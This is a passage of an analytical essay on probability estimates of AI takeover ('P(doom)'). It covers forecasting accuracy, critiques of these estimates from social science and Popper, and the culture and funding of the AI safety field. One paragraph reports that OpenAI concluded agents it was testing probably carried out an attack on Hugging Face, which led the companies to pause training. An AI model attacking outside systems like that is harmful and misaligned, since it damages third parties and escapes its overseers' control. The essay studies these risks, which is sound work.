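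The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because past research had found that subject experts forecast less well. The results so far don't support that preference on AI questions, and they give little support to relying on individual judgement either. Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.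 Both formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their level of concern about existential risk. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a modest relationship, but nobody can yet use these records to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

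Forecasts in a later survey were also too low. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute asked a panel in late 2025 to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years earlier than expected. A reader pointed out that it had solved 5 of 15 problems, while the previous best models had each solved one. With so few problems, luck can easily move a score by ten points. Still, the error is in the same direction as the tournament's, and the panel seems to have noticed it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

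Such errors are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are weaker evidence about takeover. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to superintelligence and a 2% chance to takeover if it arrives, for a total of 0.8%. If the test scores persuade her that superintelligence is certain, her total rises to only 2%. The tournament's superforecasters reasoned similarly, since their median for extinction reached only 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. To go higher, they would need to change their minds about what such a system would do. Faster progress could give them one reason, because it would leave less time for precautions, but programming tests don't measure the size of that effect. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate the pace of progress, as Lifland and Kokotajlo somewhat did for 2025.

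### Accuracy over 25 years

Very few people have made precise forecasts and then waited decades for the answers. Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to assess, or depend on information that nobody can now find. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best exception, a small study by Tetlock. He asked 13 people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

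A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters separated the events that happened from those that didn't. The score is roughly the chance that a country that acquired nuclear weapons had received a higher forecast than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
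| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. They also show that the decline depends on the subject. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast because a country needs a few well-defined things to build them, whereas borders change for various local reasons. A former prediction-market trader makes the point more generally in a comment on *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, saying he can be almost certain that the Sun will exist in ten years but has no idea how a coin will land then.

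Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their findings. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. They also had forecasters answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell 1% from one in a million.

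The measure in the table also tests only how well a forecaster ranks events by likelihood, so one who divided every probability by ten would get the same result. AI takeover is a single event with nothing to rank it against, and the argument is about whether its probability should be 0.1% or 10%.

The study's closest parallel to AI takeover is nuclear war, which had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons gave an 11% chance that someone would use one in combat within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, that single event would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a worse average log score than the others, 3.21 against 2.63. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the century to 2097, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the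 better record wouldn't help a reader choose between their forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that tournaments about catastrophes should use the log score, because a forecaster who dismisses a disaster that then happens loses much more under it. The log score improves forecasters' incentives but does not supply the outcomes needed to build a track record.

### Holding forecasters to account

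Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a stated probability at least lets other people hold the forecaster to account, whereas someone who calls a takeover "very unlikely" can later claim to have meant almost anything. If forecasters publish probabilities for this year's AI test scores, laws and accidents, readers can compare them with what happens. Readers then have a reason to discount a forecaster who calls the danger hype if AI progress keeps surprising her, or one who keeps predicting disasters that don't arrive.

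With numbers, readers can also catch a mistake before any outcome is known. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of takeover to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. Nobody could have caught the error if she had said only "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

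This defence works well for the forecasts that surround a P(doom) but poorly for the P(doom) itself. If 2100 arrives without a takeover, a person who said 10% gets a log score of 0.11 (lower is better), the same as someone who gave 90% to an ordinary event that happened, and hardly anyone would call that a failure. If a takeover does happen, a person who said 0.01% gets a terrible score, but there may be nobody left to record it. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is more exposed to a bad score, because survival would give him about 6.9.

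## What the calculations leave out about society

Even a forecaster who predicted every AI test score correctly could be badly wrong about a takeover, because the outcome also depends on who builds the AI systems, who pays for them, and what governments and the public do when something goes wrong. Critics say most calculations ignore these conditions. Their most systematic evidence is Bareis and colleagues' review of 81 journal articles.

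### A review of 81 articles

On 27 September 2024 the reviewers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 of the other 188 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 of those during closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 articles, using a common coding sheet.

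They asked how the articles define AI and connect it with existential risk, how the articles treat time and probability, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the articles discuss.

On definitions, they found that many articles present AI as a rival that people measure against themselves in games and tests. A considerable share describe dangerous AI as conscious or self-aware without showing how a machine could become so. They also found that calculations of odds and dates are very common. One author, Turchin, put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5% and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it appeared.

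The third question had the most striking answer, which was that almost none of the articles dealt properly with any background condition. Bareis and colleagues expected, but did not find, discussion of the international struggle over computer chips, financial bubbles, inflation, the costs of climate change, right-wing populism, the growing influence of China and Africa, and the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. These conditions matter to a forecast because, for example, a company that can't buy chips can't train a large model, even if algorithms improve.

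They name three exceptions. Thorstad's article on the singularity hypothesis discusses physical and economic bottlenecks. Singler argues that stories about an AI apocalypse affect how people see themselves now. Leggett compares runaway AI to corporate capitalism, which on this account already manipulates people better than any person could, with the single goal of a return on capital.

The finding is limited because the search is now two years old and covered only work in the two databases. It therefore missed Carlsmith's report, Freitas-Groff's reference classes and *AI 2027*, none of which was a journal article. The reviewers also acknowledge that critics of the field seem to publish elsewhere, which would make the sample more one-sided than the whole debate.

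The coding also involved a lot of interpretation. The reviewers don't count the articles that mentioned each condition, and their summary includes partial counterexamples. Turchin ties the chance of a breakthrough to the number of researchers, which depends on funding. Yampolskiy bases his pessimism partly on how few AI projects build in safety mechanisms. These are economic and institutional conditions, even if neither author goes far into them. So when the reviewers say "almost none" of the articles discussed such conditions, they mean that almost none discussed them as fully as the reviewers wanted.

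The reviewers also argue that attention should move from hypothetical catastrophes to present harms. They call existential risks from AI "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They sometimes stretch the evidence to support this position. For example, they say that Marc Andreessen's ties to the US vice president helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen puts that risk at 0%. This doesn't make their main finding about academic authors wrong.

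### How society drops out

Bareis and colleagues blame the omission on a picture of AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. An analyst with this picture starts from a rising curve of ability, marks where it passes human level, and asks what a machine above that point could do to the world. The analyst usually imagines today's world, with the same institutions, users and habits, even though the machine has had fifteen more years of improvement.

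Suppose the analyst asks whether an AI system in 2040 could shut down the electricity supply. If the analyst answers yes because today's grid has weak software, they have forgotten that engineers will have had fifteen years of earlier AI systems to help them find and repair its flaws. The same mistake can also make the risk look too low, as when the analyst answers no because human operators control the grid today, forgetting that power companies may have replaced most of them by 2040 to save money.

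Some authors have a reason for leaving society out. Jilk, whose article is in the sample, describes an intelligence explosion as an "inexorable process" that follows once somebody builds a machine with enough ability and the right drives. If that process took only a few days, legislatures and courts would have no time to act. But in the years before it, society would still have determined which company built the machine first, how carefully the company tested it, and how many rivals were close behind. A sudden explosion is therefore a reason to ignore institutions only during those few days.

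The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a related mistake in *If and Then*. He criticized people who discussed the ethics of brain implants and immortality as though nanotechnology were about to deliver them. They begin with an "if" about a barely possible technology, follow it with a "then" that seems to need attention now, and by the end have dropped the "if". For example, if doctors could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might be close to murder. But people go on to say that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder, although nobody knows whether the research will succeed.

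Nordmann thinks writers lose the "if" partly because they describe technology as an irresistible force of nature. He says they overlook how much a society invests in a technology, how it spreads, and how people take it into their culture. He contrasts such writing with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. It led people to ask whether the warming would continue and whether they could stop it, which are questions about the past and present.

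Giving a takeover a 5% chance should protect people from the mistake Nordmann criticizes, which is treating a possible future as certain. That criticism fits a scenario that takes superintelligence for granted better than it fits Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, which starts with a 65% chance that anyone will be able to build the relevant systems. But a forecaster can acknowledge the uncertainty and still treat superintelligence like the weather, as something people can only prepare for, even though they can decide whether to build it.

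AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, mainly objects that people turn a speculative assumption about future AI into a fixed constraint on every other policy (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). The group would prefer to treat the arrival of such AI as one possible result of policy, which governments could promote or avoid.

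Loi and colleagues also describe a route to disaster that they think the calculations neglect, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and the world therefore can't deal with threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, and suspect that analysts neglect it because short chains of causes are easier to model. Their suspicion has some support, because people tend to give a route a lower total probability when they split it into more steps. But Loi and colleagues offer no evidence that the two routes are about equally plausible, and they concede that the bias they suspect needs empirical research. Calling the routes "comparably plausible" is also a rough estimate of probability, the kind of judgement they distrust in others.

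In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) traces speculation about AI to the science fiction that inspired many engineers and to religious hopes of immortality. He notes that people who study existential risk are mostly white men at well-funded institutions in rich Western countries. He also objects that books by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pay too little attention to conflicts between human interests, which have political, economic and cultural causes.

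The conflict of interests matters most for an estimate. Forecasters often ask whether a superintelligence would be "aligned", meaning that it would do what people want, but people want different things. A machine that obeyed a dictator would be aligned with him, and his use of it would not count as an AI takeover, though few other people would feel safe. The forecasters' narrow background matters less directly. People with similar lives may make the same errors, which averaging can't remove, though this background doesn't in itself make any estimate false.

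Grba is less reliable on forecasting itself. He claims that even the best forecasters do no better than guessing when they look three to five years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues studied specialists whose nuclear forecasts did far better than guessing over 25 years. Grba also believes that technology, the economy and social relations shape one another so continuously that forecasts of the whole are inherently unreliable. That is a claim about what anyone could ever calculate, and Karl Popper was its most famous defender.

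### Popper's argument against predicting history

Popper was attacking "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end. Many Marxists, for example, thought that the fall of capitalism was inevitable. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the preface that Popper wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has three steps:

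1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step rests on logic, since anyone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. AI takeover seems to fit the argument very well, because it depends on what researchers learn about building powerful machines and controlling them.

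Popper also argued that being able to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they know that the conditions will hold in the solar system, which is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human society has none of these properties.

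He made a similar point about trends. Unlike a law of nature, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. One example is Moore's Law, the forecast that chipmakers would keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Nordmann points out that the computer industry used the forecast as a plan, which helped make it come true. Anyone who extends the curve is therefore predicting that companies will keep paying for the doubling.

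The argument is strong against some forecasts but weak against others. Its second step holds for what a discovery will contain, but people can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made. In 1990 nobody could have written out the sequence of the human genome, but biologists planned to have it within fifteen years and essentially finished in thirteen. AI systems' time horizons grew in 2025 at about the rate that the *AI 2027* model projected, although its authors could not have said in advance which discoveries would be responsible. Popper himself allowed some predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

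His conclusion is also about science. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse quotes him as denying that any scientific theory of historical development could serve as a basis for prediction. People can still hold credences about the future, but if unforeseeable discoveries will shape history, those credences should stay well away from 0% and 100%.

Popper's readers should worry about the confident forecasts. Yampolskiy, who puts doom at 99.9%, has to be almost certain that nobody will discover how to control a superintelligence, and Andreessen, who puts it at 0%, has to be certain that nobody will discover how to build a dangerous one. Both claim to know what science will find, and so does a critic who dismisses takeover as a fantasy. Somebody who says "perhaps 10%, but it could easily be 1% or 40%" claims much less. Popper's argument supports the charge of scientism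 against people who present a P(doom) as a scientific result, but it gives little reason to criticize people who present it as a guess.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Predictions about society can also affect what they predict, which Popper called the "Oedipus effect". In the legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent it, so he grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. The people who build, buy and regulate AI read forecasts about it and may act on them, whereas a forecast of an asteroid's path doesn't change the path unless somebody tries to deflect the asteroid.

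A simple example shows how much depends on what they do. Suppose that the risk of takeover is 1% if society responds strongly to the danger, with strict testing and the power to stop a reckless project, and 20% if it responds weakly. If s is the chance of a strong response, then

total risk = s × 1% + (1 − s) × 20%

| Chance of a strong response | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 16.2% |
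| 50% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1% |

If the risk of a takeover is 1% with a strong response and 20% without one, raising the chance of a strong response from 20% to 80% cuts the total risk from 16.2% to 4.8%, even though the machines are the same. An engineer who knew that the 1% and 20% risks were exactly right would still need a political forecast to estimate the total.

The formula also shows that two people can give the same P(doom) for different reasons. One may say 10.5% because she thinks strong and weak responses are equally likely, and the other because he thinks the machines will be equally dangerous whatever anybody does. If governments then agreed on strict controls and enforced them, her estimate should fall to 1% and his should stay at 10.5%.

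Now suppose that people react to the published figure, and that the chance of a strong response rises steadily with it, from 20% if experts announce a risk of 4.8% to 80% if they announce 16.2%. Announcing 16.2% would cause enough alarm to lower the risk to 4.8%, while announcing 4.8% would cause enough complacency to raise it to 16.2%. Only an announcement of 10.5% would remain correct, because it would make strong and weak responses equally likely.

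If people react suddenly, there may be no figure that stays correct once it is published. Suppose that legislators ignore every estimate below 10% and act on every estimate of 10% or more, so that the chance of a strong response jumps from 20% to 80%. Any published figure below 10% then leaves the risk at 16.2%, and any figure of 10% or more lowers it to 4.8%. Whatever the experts publish will be wrong, even if they understand both the machines and the legislators perfectly. In reality, any one person's P(doom) probably has only a tiny effect on the outcome, but the effect could matter for a figure that governments had agreed to use.

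Warnings can also make the danger worse. A forecast that superintelligence is near and will give its owner enormous power may persuade investors and governments to speed up its development. Bareis and colleagues accuse companies of promoting talk of human-level AI to increase their value. If the accusation is right, a frightening forecast can attract money to AI development.

### The missing baseline

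Forecasters would struggle to avoid these complications by assuming that nobody acts to reduce the risk, as asteroid estimates normally do. Such a baseline is hard to describe for AI because many precautions are also part of the product, and an industry without them would have little to sell. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer as well as worth buying, and guarding a model against theft protects the public along with the company's trade secrets.

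A more practical baseline would assume that laws and company practices stay as they were on some date. Climate scientists do something similar when they project warming under present policies. But an AI baseline can go out of date within weeks, as happened in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that agents it was testing had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which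 called on the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed.

By contrast, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that the US president had rejected the idea of holding AI back.

A forecast made in June that assumed company practices would stay fixed would have been out of date by September. The pauses followed an attack, not a new P(doom), so they are better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they respond to forecasts. Years of warnings may have made the companies quicker to react, but nobody can tell by how much. The pauses, which lasted a few weeks, were also much weaker than the strong response in the example. They are a reason to raise the chance of a strong response, but only somewhat, given the president's opposition.

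The lack of a baseline will also make it hard to judge the forecasts afterwards. If 2100 arrives without a takeover, people who gave 20% can say that their warnings worked, and people who gave 0.1% can say that there was never any danger. People still argue this way about the computer failures many expected on 1 January 2000, because programmers repaired a lot of software beforehand. Forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing conditional estimates. Someone who gave a 1% chance of takeover under a strong response and 20% under a weak one, and defined both in advance, would be accountable for the estimate that matched the actual response.

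### Whether the omission is unavoidable

Defenders of the estimates can fairly reply that careful forecasters do think about society. Carlsmith's premises cover the incentives to build dangerous systems and the chance that people will correct early failures. The teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued about regulation, and some forecasters in the follow-up study lowered their estimates when policymakers began to take AI more seriously. Loi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that even the essay they use as an example of technological determinism, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses governments that use AI to rule as autocracies.

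However, these forecasters usually give a single number that covers many things. Carlsmith's 40% chance that power-seeking by AI would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone has to account for elections, wars, share prices, courts and the habits of a billion users. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% may have considered all of these or none. Such estimates still depend on assumptions about society, so it is wrong to say they leave society out. But readers can't see those assumptions, and a forecaster who had to write them down might find some of them hard to defend.

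The estimates' neglect of society also doesn't show that they are too high, because social changes could raise or lower the risk. A shortage of chips would slow AI development, but it might also leave the most powerful systems in the hands of two or three companies that nobody could supervise. A collapse in the value of AI companies might stop a dangerous project or lead its managers to dismiss the safety staff. Populist governments might ban the technology or remove the rules on it. Loi and colleagues present the path from weak democracy to failed coordination as a rival to the danger from misaligned AI, but it would also raise the risk of takeover by making a strong response less likely.

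No calculation can fully account for how society will change. By Popper's argument, a forecaster can't list the inventions and institutions that nobody has yet imagined. A published figure may change the behaviour that it depends on. The meaning of "takeover" also depends partly on culture. By 2080, AI systems might run the courts, the banks and the army because voters have repeatedly chosen to let them. The voters could in theory take back control, but they never do. Some people today would call that a takeover and others good government, and the people of 2080 might find the distinction strange. A forecaster can settle on a definition now, but the resulting probability may not describe what people will care about by then.

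These limits affect how exact and how lasting an estimate can be, but they don't prevent a forecaster from including society in it. A forecaster can leave room for unknown responses, allow for the effect of publication, and state a definition. Election forecasters and insurers routinely include human behaviour in their calculations. The neglect that Bareis and colleagues found is mostly a failure of practice, which economists, historians and political scientists could help to correct.

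The repair would make the estimates more honest, but it might not make them more accurate, because nobody has records of how societies respond to superintelligence like the ones insurers have of how drivers behave. An analyst who can only say that the chance of a strong response is between 20% and 80% should put the risk of takeover between about 5% and 16%, even if the estimates of 1% with a strong response and 20% without one are exactly right.

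## How the numbers gain authority

Most officials who hear a P(doom) can't check the reasoning behind it and have never met the person who produced it. The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why people in that position often prefer a figure to an expert's word. He called quantification a "technology of distance". People who know and trust one another can rely on personal judgement, but strangers want figures that anyone could reproduce by following the same rules.

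One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936, federal law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Power companies, railways and rival agencies attacked the Corps' figures, and Porter argues that this pressure, more than any scientific ambition among the engineers, produced detailed rules for counting costs and benefits. British actuaries of the 1850s had a more secure position and resisted such rules. They told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound.

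The Corps' rules let outsiders catch a biased engineer, because a railway's accountant could redo the calculations, but nobody can check a P(doom) that way. Carlsmith's reviewers reached very different totals from the same six premises, so each total depended mostly on who produced it. An official who hears "10%" is getting one person's judgement in a form that people normally use for results that don't depend on who produced them.

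Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. They say people tend to trust any risk with a number attached more than one described in words, because most of the probabilities they meet come from a sound method. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and funds much of the work on AI risk. They compare its work on tropical diseases (where members can at least count patients), cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that claims to technical expertise, including the ranking and measuring of causes, are central to how members justify their giving.

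### From a hunch to a headline

Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Suppose a researcher has a vague fear of advanced AI, and she writes 10% when asked for a percentage in a survey. The organizers combine her answer with thousands of others, a reporter chooses one result, an editor shortens it to a headline, and a minister who reads it concludes that the danger is serious.

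A survey result can lose a lot of information as people repeat it, even if no one lies. A reporter could accurately quote 5%, 10% or 14.4% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. An editor who shortens the 10% result to "AI experts see a 10% chance of extinction" leaves out the question's other outcome (a severe loss of power), its mention of losing control, and the fact that 85% of the researchers didn't reply.

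Some of the people who worry about AI also work to publicize such figures. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety field, said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the field has its own polling organizations, which measure what share of the public expects AI to kill everyone and pass the results to journalists and policymakers. She added that other interests have long used polls and think tanks the same way. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropic money places journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for a consensus. It would be a mistake to treat such a list as a sample of expert opinion, but the list doesn't show how many readers do.

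### Lina Khan's 15%

People can interpret the same number very differently. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling her outlook techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% has the same midpoint, but he offers it as a warning.

Khan's description makes sense if she was comparing herself with Yudkowsky, since she gives humanity an 85% chance and he gives it less than 5%. A safety engineer would be more likely to compare her 15% risk with the risks people accept from other machines. Her figure is close to the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, which is 1 in 6, or 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of Khan's, or 0.015%. The typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament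 would not meet that standard either, because the median estimate for extinction alone was 0.38%, about 25 times as high.

Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to give up what they call the "charade of quantification" and state their alarm in words, as the Center for AI Safety did in its one-sentence statement. But people misunderstand words just as badly. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he and his colleagues had agreed to warn of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Khan at least exposed the misunderstanding by giving a number. If she had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have learned how much danger she thought an optimist could accept.

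### The culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in the field come to share beliefs and spread them. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing and judging knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that the team first looked at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund, which closed after his company went bankrupt in 2022. The researchers analysed four parts of the field's culture: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

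Their main claim is that the field recruits people and produces knowledge through the same activities, so each supports the other. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. In her spare time she reads research that other forum members posted. If she later gives her P(doom) in a survey, she will answer as an expert, although she learned most of what she knows about the subject from people who were already worried. The study describes this process in detail but doesn't measure how much the process changes anyone's estimate.

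Much of the research on the forums has not been peer reviewed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers find review too slow for a field that changes every few months. Machine learning researchers in general also post papers before review, so AI safety differs from the rest of machine learning only in degree. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and a professional job in the field isn't enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper that proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats two warnings from Ahmed and colleagues, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it could become a monoculture.

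Porter noticed that high-energy physicists rely on reputation, and that they need fewer formal rules because they know one another well. AI safety researchers likewise know whose 10% estimate to take seriously and what that person has written, while a minister usually knows neither.

These activities also share a funder. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the organization has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on the transition to powerful AI. Coefficient Giving employed Carlsmith and Cotra when they produced their estimates, and it paid for the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises and the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A funder worried about AI risk has therefore paid for a large share of the research on how serious that risk is. But the results often didn't support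 the funder's concern. For example, the superforecasters gave a much lower total probability than Carlsmith did.

### Selection, signalling and overlap

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that several social pressures push estimates upwards. One is self-selection. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who think it might end the world are more likely to work on safety.

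This selection effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 students read the same arguments, and 100 of them put the risk at 20% while the other 900 put it at 1%. Their average is 2.9%. If half of the worried students go into AI safety but only one in fifty of the others do, the field gains 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones, with an average estimate of about 15%. The average in a survey of the field would be about five times as high as in a survey of all the students, even though nobody had exaggerated or changed their mind.

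The example doesn't show which average is closer to the truth, because the 100 worried students may have understood the arguments better. Real-world evidence, such as Field's correlation between familiarity and concern, has the same limitation. A better study would question students before they heard the arguments, follow them all for several years, and compare those who joined the field with those who didn't. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may refuse jobs building it. A survey of AI developers would then miss some of the most worried people.

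The second suspicion is that people give a high P(doom) to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that this "seems" to happen and offer no measurements. If they are right, people should give higher figures to their colleagues than they give anonymously, which a survey could test. The existing figures fit the idea poorly. Well-known people in the field have given estimates ranging from 5% (Carlsmith's original figure) to 95% or more (Yudkowsky's), and if the field required a high number, Carlsmith should have had trouble being accepted. Some people may still exaggerate their estimates to impress their friends, just as an investor may say 0% to impress a different audience.

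Narayanan and Kapoor's third suspicion is that people with a high P(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting, as many forecasters are also effective altruists. The size of this overlap varies from group to group. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting. The experts also gave much higher estimates of AI risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although the two groups differed in many other ways. So few superforecasters had attended a meeting that the overlap can't have done much to inflate their median of 0.38%. It may matter more on forecasting sites that anyone can join.

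### Pressures towards low estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures. That burden of proof may be fair in a debate about legislation, but it can't establish whether the figures are too high.

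Commercial interest is one such reason. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might look bad, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but researchers who expect such treatment may avoid alarming subjects altogether.

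Companies can also profit from alarm, as Bareis and colleagues complain. Transformer describes executives who warn of catastrophe and then present their own firm as the safe one to build the technology. An executive might therefore gain by calling AI in general dangerous but lose by calling his own next product dangerous. The profit motive alone doesn't show whether his P(doom) is too high or too low.

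Fear of ridicule probably led researchers to give lower estimates in public for many years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the suspicion they faced to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Ahmed, who found most of the people she interviewed earnest, told Overthink that many of them wanted a place to discuss their fears without stigma. The same person can feel pressure to sound worried inside such a group and calm outside it, and might then give different numbers to different listeners.

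### The comparison with religion

Saphra was describing a suspicion, but several critics have seriously made the comparison to religion. Horgan's 2008 article, which called visions of the Singularity pseudoscientific, also called the Singularity a religious idea. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), attributes three dogmas to Singularitarians: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation's main duty is to prevent this or make the result benign. He also mocks the "AItheists", who are certain that no machine could ever be truly intelligent, and considers both groups wrong.

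The anthropologist Beth Singler is more interested in understanding believers than in refuting them. Her *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on fieldwork, online and in person, among people who expect technology to transform humanity, and describes their hope and despair about the end of the world as they know it.

Like members of some religious sects, AI believers expect a superhuman being, a final crisis, and either paradise or destruction, and some give a tenth of their income to the cause. But people who feared nuclear war in the 1950s also expected a final crisis, and the bombs were real. The comparison would be much more damaging if it showed that believers ignored contrary evidence, as some sects have when the world didn't end on the predicted day. Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, published a list of the predictions they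 had got wrong, though a determined critic could say that sects revise their dates too. Ahmed proposed a fair test in her 2024 interview with Overthink, when she wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed, which will be between 2027 and 2029.

### The TESCREAL bundle

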